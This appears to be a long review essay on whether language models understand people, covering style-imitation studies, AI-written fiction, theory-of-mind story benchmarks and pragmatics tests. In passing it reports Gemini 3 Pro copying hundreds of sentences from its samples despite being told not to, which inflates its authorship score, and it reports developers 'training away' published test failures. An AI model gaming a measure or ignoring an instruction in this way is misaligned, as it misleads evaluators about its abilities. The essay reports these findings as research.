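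A better reason to doubt that style is all surface comes from Chakrabarty and Dhillon's analysis of the explanations readers gave for their choices. Lay readers mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity. The trained writers mentioned narrative voice, imagery and the characters' inner lives, so an excerpt they preferred probably had to make someone's thoughts convincing. A description may include the narrator's visit to her mother in hospital but leave out that she spends it resenting the flowers. Choosing that detail seems to take a little psychological insight.

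A model could choose the detail because it has inferred how this woman would feel, or because this author's narrators always resent something. Either process can produce the same sentence in a passage of up to 450 words. The experiment makes it plausible that a model can acquire a style with little or no gain in social understanding, but it doesn't show how much social understanding GPT-4o already had.

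### Imitating people who are not famous

In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could imitate 400 ordinary writers of emails, blogs, forum posts and news articles. For each text, they gave a model five other samples by the same person and a summary of what to write. They evaluated the results with four programs instead of human judges. One program picked the likeliest author from a list, another decided whether two texts had the same author, a third measured how far a text was from the author's usual habits, and a fourth looked for signs of AI writing.

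The results depended heavily on the kind of writing. The program that compared pairs of texts attributed about 95% to 97% of the imitated news articles and emails to the right person, but only 50% to 66% of the forum posts and 17% to 21% of the blog posts. Providing ten samples instead of two made little difference.

The success with news is less impressive because some models did nearly as well without seeing any of the journalist's writing. When Wang and colleagues gave these models only the summary, the program that picks authors from a list still placed the right journalist among its top five candidates for 84% to 88% of the articles, compared with 87% to 93% when the same models had seen samples. The researchers attribute this to subject matter. If only one journalist on the list covers copper prices, an article about copper prices will look like that journalist's work whoever wrote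 it.

The models in that study date from 2024 and early 2025. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested how well six newer models, including GPT 5.2 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, could imitate 100 Amazon reviewers. For each reviewer, each model read three reviews, about 2,100 words in total, and wrote a new one about a product from a different category, so that it could not rely on the subject matter.

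To score the imitations, the researchers used a program that turns a text into a list of numbers, trained so that texts by the same author get similar lists. If each list is treated as an arrow, two texts are alike when their arrows point the same way. For arrows a and b, the cosine distance is:

d(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The distance is 0 when the arrows point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. To decide how close an imitation had to be, the researchers measured pairs of genuine reviews. Two reviews by the same person were 0.197 apart on average, and two by different people were 0.371 apart. A threshold of 0.2648 best separated the two kinds of pair, so an imitation passed if it was closer than that to the reviews the model had read. If one pair of each kind is picked at random, the two reviews by the same person are closer together about 96% of the time.

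Gemini 3 Pro passed with 32.5% of its reviews. Claude Opus 4.5 passed with 2.5%, Grok 4.1 Fast with 1.5%, and the other three models never passed.

Gupta and Ishihara then checked how Gemini had done it. Under the simpler of their two prompts, its reviews contained 743 sentences that matched the samples exactly. One was "I shop on Amazon for everything and think they are great". The reviewers themselves had repeated only 58 sentences between one set of three reviews and another. The second prompt told the models not to copy any sentences or phrases, but Gemini still copied 690 sentences.

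Near-copies were common too. The researchers measured them with a Jaccard score, which is the number of three-word sequences that two sentences share, divided by the number that appear in either. For example, one reviewer wrote "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and the generated review replaced "fitbit" with "the developers". The two sentences share five of their ten distinct sequences, for a score of 0.5. The researchers averaged each reviewer's highest score. Gemini's average was above 0.9, while the reviewers' own average, from comparing their reviews with each other, was 0.33. The other five models scored below the reviewers, which means they repeated the reviewers' habitual phrases less than the reviewers themselves did.

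Copying is a shortcut here, much like LOOK-UP's table. The distance measure doesn't show whether a model has learned how someone writes or pasted in what they wrote, so Gemini's 32.5% can't be taken as a measure of how well it learns a style. Some of its advantage may come from imitation of style, and measuring its reviews again without the copied sentences would show how much.

The failures are hard to interpret as well, because a model's own habits can reveal it even when it has captured a person's enthusiasm, grudges and sense of humour. Gupta and Ishihara trained a classifier on word frequencies to tell the six models and the human reviewers apart, and it was right about 87% of the time. Contractions such as "I've" and "don't" were among its most useful clues. Several were listed twice, presumably because the classifier counted curly and straight apostrophes as different characters, so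 punctuation may have helped it tell the writers apart.

Even imitations of famous people can be easy to detect. Alsadhan (2026), in *Decoding AI Authorship*, asked three models from 2024 for poems in the style of Walt Whitman and William Wordsworth and tweets in the style of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, giving only the name and a topic. Classifiers could easily tell the imitations from the originals. The most useful clue was perplexity, which measures how badly a separate language model predicts a text. For n tokens, it is e to the power of −(1/n) × Σ log p, where p is the probability that the separate model gave to each actual token. The imitations were more regular than the originals, though they came close on simpler measures such as readability.

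The method may matter more than the age of the model. After training on an author's complete works, GPT-4o fooled Pangram and won over trained writers, while much newer models mostly failed when given three product reviews to work from. The comparison is rough because one study used human judges and the other used software. An imitation that fails an authorship program may still be good enough to fool a busy person reading a fraudulent email.

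### Explaining too much

A 450-word excerpt gives a writer little opportunity to decide what readers learn and when. Russell and colleagues looked for such decisions in full stories of about 5,000 words. They took 10,272 published short stories and had a language model infer a writing prompt from each. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then wrote their own stories from the same prompts. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the five, also answered 304 questions about every story, such as how often it jumps in time. Human checkers reviewed a sample of 240 answers, and their agreement with the model was 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

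The researchers then excluded every question about style and trained a classifier on the rest. It scored 93.2% at separating human stories from AI ones, on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. When the researchers had clichés, purple prose and similar faults rewritten in 278 of Gemini's stories, the score for that model's stories fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%.

| Feature of the story | AI stories | Human stories |
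|---|---|---|
| Narrator comments explicitly on the theme | 77% | 52% |
| Dialogue serves philosophical debate | 59% | 34% |
| Story has no subplots | 79% | 57% |
| Story addresses the reader directly | 7% | 28% |
| Story conveys emotion through bodily sensations | 81% | 38% |
| Story names emotions explicitly | 8% | 29% |

A typical AI story about grief ends with the narrator stating what the grieving character has learned. This could be a sign that the model has a poor idea of its reader. Under Grice's maxim of quantity, how much a writer should say depends on what the reader can work out. If a widower spends 5,000 words failing to throw away his wife's coat, then gives it to a neighbour on the last page, most readers don't need to be told that letting go is a form of love. A writer who adds this line has either misjudged the reader or not considered the reader at all.

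But the figures on emotion point the other way. Human writers are more willing to say simply that a character felt afraid, while the models describe a tightening chest and a cold sweat. If the models generally underestimated their readers, they should state the fear as well as the moral. The combination looks more like a set of habits, since the models seem to apply "show, don't tell", old advice from creative writing courses, to feelings but not to themes.

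Elkins suggests that the habit may come from how developers train models. Training to follow instructions may reward literal compliance over exploration, and safety training may discourage some kinds of conflict. Before ChatGPT, she and a colleague fine-tuned GPT-2 and GPT-3 on individual authors and got distinctive voices, even for writers as unusual as Faulkner and Borges. One of their experiments produced dirty jokes and invitations to "smoke weed", unlike the usual style of a modern chatbot. She offers the training explanation only as a hypothesis, because the old and new experiments also differ in their models, data, prompts and settings.

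Models may also state the moral of a story partly because of the people who rate their outputs. The lay readers in the novelists study liked writing that was easier to follow. If the raters who help to train chatbots have similar tastes, a model that states the moral may be writing what those raters prefer. It would then have learned something about readers, but not about the readers of literary fiction.

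Two experiments could help separate these explanations. The first would give one model the same story premises before and after its instruction training, and count how often the narrator explains the theme. The second would ask a model for two versions of a story, one for readers who know that the widower's wife died wearing the coat and one for readers who don't. A model that keeps track of what its readers know should explain the coat only to the second group, while one that has merely learned to explain less, or more, will treat both groups alike.

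For now, the comparison somewhat favours the humans, because an editor had accepted their stories, while the models worked from a premise that another model had guessed. Over half of the human narrators also commented on the theme. Narrators who do so are only about 1.5 times as common in AI stories, so a single story's closing moral is weak evidence of who wrote it, and even weaker evidence of whether that author understands people.

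Plot twists may be more revealing. Elkins argues that a good plot has to feel surprising as it happens and inevitable afterwards. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Darcy's letter shocks Elizabeth, who has misjudged both him and Wickham, but Austen has already planted clues to Wickham's evasiveness. For this to work, the reader has to be confident in a false belief, as Sally is, and Austen has to keep track of that belief for many chapters while leaving enough evidence to overturn it. Russell and colleagues found that revelations that make readers reinterpret earlier scenes are more characteristic of human stories than of AI ones.

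Even this could reflect a weakness in planning rather than in understanding people. A model normally writes a story in one pass from start to finish, and Elkins thinks this makes it hard to coordinate an early clue with a late surprise. A person who had to dictate a mystery novel without notes or revisions might also forget to plant the clues. Elkins reports preliminary findings that the same model writes markedly different fiction depending on the prompting and the workflow. A model that could draft, reread and revise might therefore do better without understanding readers any better.

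### What a convincing imitation is evidence of

The fine-tuned models imitated famous novelists better than the 28 trained writers did, but stylistic fidelity does not seem to be a good measure of how well someone understands people. If it were, training GPT-4o on the works of one novelist would have made it understand people better than the writers did, which almost nobody would accept. It is much more plausible that the writers understood people perfectly well and were worse at imitating a novelist such as Moshfegh.

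Failure to imitate a style is not very informative either, as with the pastiche of Dickens. A model that fails to pass as an Amazon reviewer might still understand what annoyed the reviewer, and skill at imitation may depend more on training data than on understanding people.

A style test can show that a model has learned regularities in someone's prose and can apply them to new material, provided that the tester has checked for copying and for clues in the subject matter. The fine-tuned models appear to have this ability. To find out whether a model understands readers, a tester would have to ask something other than which passage sounds more like Moshfegh. The tester could give the model a narrator who is lying to herself, forbid it to say so, and then ask readers what they think is true. A model that has only learned the voice may produce a narrator whom readers believe.

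## Theory-of-mind tests built on short stories

A pastiche rarely shows whether its author has worked out what each character believes, but a researcher can ask directly. Most theory-of-mind tests for language models consist of a short story followed by a question about what someone in it believes, wants or will do. These tests are easy to run and mark. Deciding what a right answer shows is harder, and researchers have argued about it since models first got high scores in early 2023.

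### The first dispute

The dispute began with the psychologist Michal Kosinski. Keller and Eisenmann explain that an assistant who did not know his hypothesis wrote forty new false-belief tasks for him, so that models could not have memorised them. In some, an object moves while someone is away, as in the Sally story. In others, a person finds a closed container with a misleading label. A model counted as solving a task only if it answered correctly in eight versions of the story, including some in which the person's belief was true.

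Kosinski tested eleven models on theory-of-mind tasks. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) reports that GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about as many as six-year-olds do. Kosinski concluded that either language models had developed theory of mind without anyone planning it, or the classic tasks do not measure it in people.

An early version of his paper went further and compared the best models to nine-year-olds. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, replied to that version within weeks. He made small changes to the stories, such as making the popcorn bag transparent, and models that had passed the original kept giving the old answer, just as a model that always repeats the label would.

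In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues gave the same tests to people and to models. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but it did badly on faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it. If a guest tells her host that the curtains are hideous, not knowing that he has just chosen them, the model has to say whether she knew. Yet this was the only test on which LLaMA2, a weaker model, beat people, as *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) points out.

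Strachan and colleagues ran follow-up tests and concluded that both results were misleading. GPT-4 tended to reply that the story did not give enough information to tell what the guest knew. When asked whether the guest more likely knew or did not know, it usually answered correctly, so its problem was excessive caution rather than a failure to infer. LLaMA2 tended to answer that the speaker did not know, even when the story suggested that she did. The speaker never knows in the original test, so this tendency raised LLaMA2's score above that of people.

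Other studies from this period also seem to contradict each other. Hu and colleagues cite one in which GPT-4 beat people at sixth-order reasoning, which means following six nested levels of what one person thinks another thinks. They cite another in which models got worse with each added level.

### Matching people's answers or their reasoning

Hu and colleagues argue that the two sides disagree partly because they are asking different questions. When someone sees an action A and attributes a mental state M to the person who performed it, we can write M = f(A), where f is the process that leads from the action to the mental state. A researcher might want to know whether a model arrives at the same M as people do, or whether it uses the same f. Most of the evidence in favour of the models concerns M, while Ullman tried to find out about f by altering the stories.

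They illustrate the difference with the mirror test, in which an experimenter puts a red dot on an animal's forehead and shows it a mirror. If the animal touches its own forehead, the experimenter concludes that it recognises itself. An engineer could program a robot to touch its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising anything, but this would not make the mirror test a bad test for children. In the same way, a false-belief task may measure theory of mind in a six-year-old and something else in GPT-4, so Kosinski's two conclusions are not the only options.

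Hu and colleagues think that researchers should concentrate on f. A practical reason to agree is that nobody can test every social situation, and a model's answers in the untested ones depend on f. It is less obvious that f has to be human-like. A pocket calculator doesn't multiply the way people do, and it is much more reliable. For most purposes, a process that works in general would be enough, even if no human mind uses it.

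Testing a model can also make it harder to study. Hu and colleagues imagine a multiplication program much like LOOK-UP, except that whenever it gets a product wrong, its maker adds the correct answer to its table. Its score keeps rising, but it never learns to multiply. They call the same practice with language models "training away". After Ullman published the transparent-bag story, a developer could train a model on similar stories, and the model's later success would be very weak evidence of theory of mind.

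Researchers usually deal with contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data, by writing new stories. Kosinski's forty tasks were newly written, although their plots were decades old. But once someone has used new stories in a test, a company can train its model on those too. If the company keeps the model on its own servers, outsiders cannot tell whether it has done so. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend testing models that anyone can download, since a downloaded copy does not change. However, these models may be weaker than the ones most people use.

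Even a completely new story can let a model answer correctly without tracking what the characters believe. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen, and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is away. A model could correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just from knowing that forks are usually kept there. To rule this out, a tester could have Anne leave the fork in the bedroom and Sally move it to the kitchen.

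### What Mary knows and what Mary does

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, looked for a different kind of weakness. In one of their stories, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions:

- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
- Will Mary pay for the crisps or report the mould?
- Mary paid for the crisps. Was that reasonable?

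The question about awareness tests explicit theory of mind, and the other two test applied theory of mind. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. The stories avoid words like "sees" and "thinks" because they might hint at what the question is about. A model has to infer that people cannot see through a Pringles can.

Language models wrote 3,600 such stories about ten kinds of everyday situation, including second-hand sales, restaurant kitchens and locked phones. Gu and colleagues kept the 1,147 that all three human checkers approved. Since 2024 they have added results for newer models, the most recent being GPT-5, from August 2025.

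| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-5 almost always recognised when a character was unaware of something, as Mary was of the mould, but in about a third of the stories it failed to predict what an unaware person would do. It also judged most of the characters unreasonable for acting as an unaware person would. When Gu and colleagues gave 150 of the questions to people, accuracy fell much less from the awareness questions to the questions about behaviour and judgement.

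Newer models do not reliably do better. OpenAI released o1-preview about a year before GPT-5, but o1-preview scored almost 20 points higher than GPT-5 on behaviour. This table is therefore a poor basis for guessing how today's best models would do.

One of GPT-4o's mistakes suggests that it overlooks what characters can know. In the story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox towards the community garden. Gu and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the neighbour would offer to help or would keep a safe distance and call animal control, and told it to think step by step. GPT-4o chose animal control, reasoning that the toolbox contained a dangerous snake and that the neighbour would be worried about safety, but it never considered how the neighbour would know about the snake.

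### What a score below chance reveals

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) examined this gap in three small models. The gap was widest in Llama-3.1-8B, which answered 99.4% of the awareness questions correctly, but only 28.9% of the behaviour questions and 26.2% of the judgement questions.

Llama's score of 28.9% on behaviour is too low to be bad luck, because someone who guessed the answers for all 1,147 stories would usually score between 47% and 53%. Reversing each of Llama's answers would give a score of 71.1%, so the model is using the facts of the story, but in a way that usually leads to the wrong answer. It most likely predicts what Mary would do if she knew everything the reader knows. Saxena and colleagues found this pattern when they read through the models' mistakes. Three-year-olds make a similar mistake when they say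 that Sally will look in the box.

A score near 50% is harder to interpret, because the model might be guessing or might be right about some kinds of story and wrong about others. GPT-4o's 49.5% on behaviour is probably not all guesswork, since Gu and colleagues found that models predicted behaviour well in stories about healthcare products and much worse in several other settings. They suggest that safety training may have made models more alert when the subject is health.

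The awareness scores may overstate the models' understanding. Every main character in *SimpleToM* is unaware of the problem, so the right answer to the awareness question is always "no", and a model that always answered "no" would score 100%. A bias towards "no" may explain the scores of some of the smallest models. A version of Llama with 1 billion parameters got 91.8% on awareness, while one with 3 billion got only 62.1%, even though the smaller model is unlikely to understand the characters better.

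The judgement question has the opposite problem, because the character's action is always reasonable. A model that tends to find fault will score badly even if it correctly infers what Mary knows. One of Saxena and colleagues' models, GPT-oss-20B, found fault almost every time and scored 3.1%. Gu and colleagues reworded the judgement question for three large models, and none of them scored above 30% on any version. The low scores therefore don't come from one unlucky wording, but they could still come from a general tendency to criticise, which would persist under any wording.

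The behaviour question is the best of the three because it offers a choice between two actions, so a habit of answering "no" does not help. If such a habit explains part of the 70-point gap between awareness and behaviour scores, Llama's 99.4% on awareness may overstate its ability to infer what Mary knows. A tester could check this by adding matched stories in which a shop assistant warns Mary about the mould, which makes "yes" the correct answer to the awareness question.

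The small models' scores also depend on the set-up. Gu and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B too, and it scored 88.1% on awareness, 38.5% on behaviour and 54.6% on judgement. Both teams found a large gap between the model's awareness and behaviour scores, but their judgement scores for it differ by 28 points.

### Reminding the model

Saxena and colleagues distinguish two explanations for the gap. The model may be unable to infer what Mary will do from what she knows, or it may have this ability but fail to use it. To test this, they reminded Llama of the character's mental state before asking about behaviour. Its score rose from 28.9% to 63.2%, and then to 69.7% when they also gave it brief extra training on a related question.

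Reminders helped larger models even more. When Gu and colleagues reminded each model of its own answer to the awareness question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgement. GPT-4o reached 82.8% on behaviour but only 42.2% on judgement. Telling GPT-4o to think step by step helped much less with behaviour than telling it to think carefully about what each person is aware of. When Gu and colleagues combined the instruction about awareness with the reminder, all three large models they tried averaged at least 94% across the three kinds of question.

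These gains are good evidence that the models can use a fact about somebody's mind once it is in front of them, but weaker evidence that they had the ability all along. The reminder identifies the fact that matters, and choosing that fact from everything else in the story is a large part of applying theory of mind. Saxena and colleagues accept that such a recovery does not prove the knowledge was already in the model.

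Help that improves a model's score on one task can also lower its score on another. When Saxena and colleagues showed Llama an answered question from a similar story, its behaviour score rose to 66.0%, but its judgement score fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. In Gu and colleagues' tests, reminding the same model of what the character knew halved its judgement score. A model that understood why Mary's ignorance matters should have improved at both tasks.

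Saxena and colleagues also tested the models on OpenToM, a set of longer stories with several characters, where the gap was smaller, never more than about 9 points. On DynToM, which follows how people's mental states change from scene to scene, the models did poorly even when the researchers gave them a correct table of everyone's mental states. Llama got 22.0% of the answers right, and Qwen-2.5-7B, the best of the three, got 42.2%. So for these models, at least, the difficulty was not just in remembering to consider what people believe.

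The largest of the three models had about 20 billion parameters, and Saxena and colleagues say the gap might be smaller, or look different, in the most capable systems. GPT-5's score of 64.4% suggests that size alone had not closed the gap by August 2025. Gu and colleagues have published all their stories, so future models may be trained on them. If a future model gets 99% on all three questions, researchers will have to check whether it has learned to apply theory of mind or only that characters in these two-sentence stories never know about the hidden problem, such as mould in a packet of crisps.

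The gap matters for possible uses of these systems. Gu and colleagues imagine a personal assistant for Matt, a professional athlete who often eats at the restaurant Bob's Burgers. The assistant has read complaints that a growth hormone has got into the restaurant's supplies. If it predicts that Matt will refuse the burger because of the hormone, it has no reason to warn him, and he may fail a drugs test. The assistant could correctly answer a question about whether Matt had read the complaints, but nobody is likely to ask it.

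### One theory or many habits

Kosinski and Gu scored models by whether they got the right answers. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, asked whether a model's answers were consistent with one another. In their view, a theory of mind is a single account of how mental states cause behaviour. Someone with such a theory should apply it in the same way to different subjects, and should be able to infer actions from mental states and mental states from actions. The theory doesn't have to match the one humans use, or even be correct.

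The first test was set in a small world in which Jason stands beside a closed box, with a covered basket about fifty steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. Jason cannot see inside, but he has a belief about what each one contains, and he likes at least one of the fruits. The task is to predict which container he will open. Because the box is closer, he should open it unless he thinks that it holds only fruit he dislikes and that the basket holds something better.

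Muchovej and colleagues asked GPT-4o about all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents. The box is the right answer in 85% of them, so a program that always answered "box" would do well. GPT-4o's answers matched a full model of beliefs, desires and effort better than they matched the "box" rule or any of the other simplified models. This result alone would have been another success to report, but the researchers continued the study.

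They then recast the same problem with films. Jason is at a foreign film festival where he does not speak the language. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each lasts two hours. He has beliefs about whether each is an action film, a romance or both. Genres replace fruit, and waiting replaces walking. Every situation in the fruit version has exactly one counterpart in the film version, so a single theory should give matching answers in both.

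The researchers used a correlation to measure how well the answers matched, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The correlation was 0.48 for predictions of what Jason would do. When they told GPT-4o what Jason had done and asked it to infer his mental state, the correlation was 0.78 for his beliefs but only 0.18 for what he liked. GPT-4o's inferences about whether Jason liked apples therefore barely predicted its inferences about action films from the corresponding behaviour.

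For the last test, Muchovej and colleagues stayed within one world and compared GPT-4o's inferences with its own predictions. Suppose GPT-4o sees Jason cross the room and infers that he likes apples and that he thinks there are apples in the box. When asked what Jason will do given that preference and belief, it should predict that he will cross the room. If it predicts that he will open the box instead, it has explained his action with mental states that it expects to lead to a different one. The researchers accepted any inference from which GPT-4o could predict the action it had seen, and it still fell short.

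This is better evidence about f than Ullman's altered stories, because a model can't fail it merely by having an unusual theory. Its main limitation is that the researchers tested only GPT-4o, in November 2024, though they expect other models to do similarly. They also don't report how consistent people are. Logically equivalent problems can feel different. For example, a person might walk fifty steps for an apple but not wait an hour and a half for a romance. This could explain some of the mismatch between the two worlds, but not why GPT-4o's inferences disagreed with its predictions within a single world.

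*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) similarly distinguishes "causal" theory of mind, which treats mental states as causes of behaviour, from "associative" theory of mind, which merely links cues to likely behaviour. A large collection of associations could explain most of the results above. A model may have learned that people trust labels, look for things where they left them, and avoid snakes. Each of these is usually true but fails when the relevant detail is changed.

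Story tests are not ideal for distinguishing skill at imitating language from social understanding, because the model takes no part in the interaction. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, therefore prefer games in which an opponent responds to the model's moves.

### Wider batteries and models that reason first

In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) tried to test far more of theory of mind than understanding false beliefs. Their test has 8,513 four-option multiple-choice items in Chinese and English, covering 46 types of task. They gave it to 22 models, from Llama-2 (2023) to late-2025 systems such as GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max. The Llama-2 models got about half the answers right, and the newest systems got more than 80%.

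Models mostly scored between 90% and 100% on task types that earlier tests for models had already used, so those tests now do little to distinguish good models from better ones. Models may have improved at the tasks or memorized them in training, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. The task types that Tong and colleagues added were much harder for models, though not for people.

The models did worst on questions about what another person can see. Half of them scored about 20% or less, below the 25% expected from guessing, while the human checkers agreed on every answer. These scores are limited evidence about social understanding, because imagining a room from the other side of the table, using only a written description, also takes spatial reasoning. GPT-5.1, which wrote most of the items, couldn't produce usable new examples of one spatial task.

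GPT-5.1's result on a task about seeing and knowing is more worrying. Children learn early that a person who has looked inside a box knows what is in it and that someone who hasn't may not. The model scored only 62% on this task, compared with 96% on questions about people who hide their emotions, which children find harder. The transparent-bag story depends on the same link between seeing and knowing. A plausible explanation is that the training text contained a great deal about hidden feelings, which are common in novels, and very little about how people learn things by looking, because writers rarely need to explain it.

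Tong and colleagues made the models reply with only a letter, which may have held some of them back. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, found that reasoning models coped consistently better than others with reworded questions and altered stories. They think these models have become more reliable at finding the right solution, and doubt that the models have acquired a new way of reasoning about minds.

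That fits the results from *SimpleToM*, where reasoning models had the three best averages. But GPT-5, also a reasoning model, still got more than a third of the behaviour questions wrong. Extra reasoning helps only if it addresses the right thing, and GPT-4o's careful reasoning about the snake never addressed the neighbour.

### How much the failures count against the models

People also make mistakes on these tests. Ullman's alterations looked trivial, but nobody had checked whether people would get them right. When Strachan and colleagues did, people also did worse on the altered stories than on the originals. Hu and colleagues, including Ullman, point this out but add that models did significantly worse than people, so the criticism is weaker but still applies.

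A model may also give a wrong answer for reasons that have little to do with understanding minds. A model that fails the transparent-bag story may not have inferred that the bag's contents are visible, much as a three-year-old who fails the Sally task may have lost track of the story. The large gains from reminders are some evidence that models, like children, do better once researchers remove a test's other demands.

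This defence works less well for the story about the mouldy crisps. In 98.5% of cases, GPT-5 had already correctly inferred what Mary could perceive. If it inferred that she was unaware of the mould, poor physical reasoning does not explain its failure to predict that she would pay for the crisps.

A better defence is that these tests use stories. Hu and colleagues point out that a child watching puppets can decide for herself what to attend to, whereas a reader assumes that a writer mentions things for a reason. By Grice's maxim of relation, a reader would expect the mould to matter. In published stories, characters nearly always discover hidden dangers like the snake in the toolbox. A model trained on such stories might choose animal control because the plot seems to be heading there, even if it could correctly predict what a real neighbour would do.

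Expectations formed by reading stories may well explain some of the mistakes, but the people who answered the same questions had also read stories, and they seem to have set those expectations aside. Such expectations also can't explain why GPT-4o contradicted itself about Jason, since little happens in that story, which involves a room with a box and a basket.

Whether these difficulties excuse the models' failures depends on the purpose of the test. Hu and colleagues argue that scientists testing whether a model can reason about beliefs should remove the geometry, unfamiliar words and misleading cues, and should test people on the same items. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to use with vulnerable people should leave those difficulties in, because an assistant's failure to warn Matt about the burger has the same consequences for him whether it misunderstood his beliefs or the restaurant's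 supply chain.

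## Tests of what speakers mean beyond their words

The theory-of-mind stories state what each character has seen. In conversation, a hearer often has to work out what the speaker knows and wants from little more than a remark. If a teacher says that some students passed, most people conclude that not all of them did. That conclusion is an implicature rather than part of the sentence's literal meaning, because the teacher could add "in fact, all of them did" without contradicting herself.

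### From "some" to "not all"

Grice would say that a teacher who knew that everyone had passed would have said so. The Rational Speech Act model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, turns this explanation into arithmetic. It describes a literal listener who knows only what the words mean, a speaker who chooses words with that listener in mind, and a pragmatic listener who reasons about the speaker. For an utterance u and a situation s:

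- Literal listener: L₀(s | u) ∝ ⟦u⟧(s) × P(s)
- Speaker: S₁(u | s) ∝ exp(α × [log L₀(s | u) − C(u)])
- Pragmatic listener: L₁(s | u) ∝ S₁(u | s) × P(s)

Here ⟦u⟧(s) is 1 if the utterance is true in the situation and 0 if it is false, and P(s) is how likely the situation was before anyone spoke. C(u) is a penalty for things like the effort of saying the utterance. The rationality α is how strongly the speaker prefers the most useful utterance. The sign ∝ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

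Suppose there are two equally likely situations, one in which some but not all of the students passed and one in which all did. The teacher can say only "some passed" or "all passed", neither utterance has a cost, and α is 1. Under the speaker's equation, she then chooses each utterance in proportion to the probability that the literal listener would give to the true situation after hearing it.

| Step | Some but not all passed | All passed |
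|---|---|---|
| Literal listener's belief after "all" | 0 | 1 |
| Literal listener's belief after "some" | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Speaker's probability of saying "some" | 1 | 1/3 |
| Pragmatic listener's belief after "some" | 3/4 | 1/4 |

If all the students passed, "all" scores 1 and "some" scores 1/2, so the teacher says "some" a third of the time. If only some passed, she always says "some", because "all" would be false. She is therefore three times as likely to say "some" when only some passed, and the pragmatic listener concludes there is a 75% chance that only some passed.

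The answer depends on the assumptions. Raising α to 4 gives a 94% probability of "not all". If the exam was so easy that the listener was already 90% sure everyone had passed, "some" raises the probability of "not all" from 10% to only 19%. The calculation also assumes that the teacher knows all the results. If she has marked only half the papers, she may be saying "some" because she doesn't yet know whether everyone passed.

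The listener must also consider what else the teacher could have said. If the teacher could just as easily have said "some but not all passed" as a third option, the pragmatic listener's answer would fall to 50%, because a teacher who meant that would have had a better way to say it. Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning*, point out that researchers often choose these alternatives by hand, which is hard for open-ended conversation. They had language models propose the alternatives instead. The suggestions worked well, but the models were less good at assessing alternatives by theoretical criteria.

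A hearer who reasons like this should be less confident that "some" means "not all" when the exam was easy or the marking is unfinished. A model that has only learned to associate "some" with "not all" will give the same answer every time.

### The first comparisons with people

Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, tested whether models could tell if an indirect reply meant yes or no. For example, if someone invited to a party replies that she has an early flight, she probably isn't coming. Models trained only to predict text and models fine-tuned on conversations both did much worse than people. Models fine-tuned on instructions also did badly if every example in a dataset came with the same instruction, but did much better if each example had its own. The researchers estimated that the best model trained only to predict text would need at least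 five times as many parameters to do as well.

They suggest that the variety of tasks helped. It is hard to know whether the extra training taught the models to interpret indirect replies or made them better at using something they had already learned from text. (The prediction argument would lead one to expect that ordinary text had taught them a good deal.)

In 2023, Jennifer Hu and colleagues compared models with people on seven phenomena: deceit, indirect requests, irony, metaphor, humour, breaches of Grice's maxims, and whether two sentences make a coherent story. Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026) report in *PILAPS* that the models fell furthest behind people on humour, irony and the maxims, and they then wrote harder questions about those three.

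### Television comedies and online comments

*PILAPS* has 1,886 multiple-choice questions, half in English and half in Mandarin Chinese. Most involve indirect yes-or-no replies or short stories written for testing. The hardest 60 in each language use dialogue from television comedies, *The Big Bang Theory* in English and *My Own Swordsman* in Chinese. Cao and colleagues gave these questions to ten native speakers of each language and to eight models. The table shows the percentage of right answers for people and four of the models.

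| | English humour | English irony | English maxims | Chinese humour | Chinese irony | Chinese maxims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66 | 85 | 79 | 67 | 90 | 91 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 78 | 95 | 87 | 85 | 95 | 90 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62 | 85 | 65 | 78 | 78 | 88 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50 | 50 | 52 | 42 | 85 | 52 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27 | 48 | 47 | 10 | 35 | 23 |

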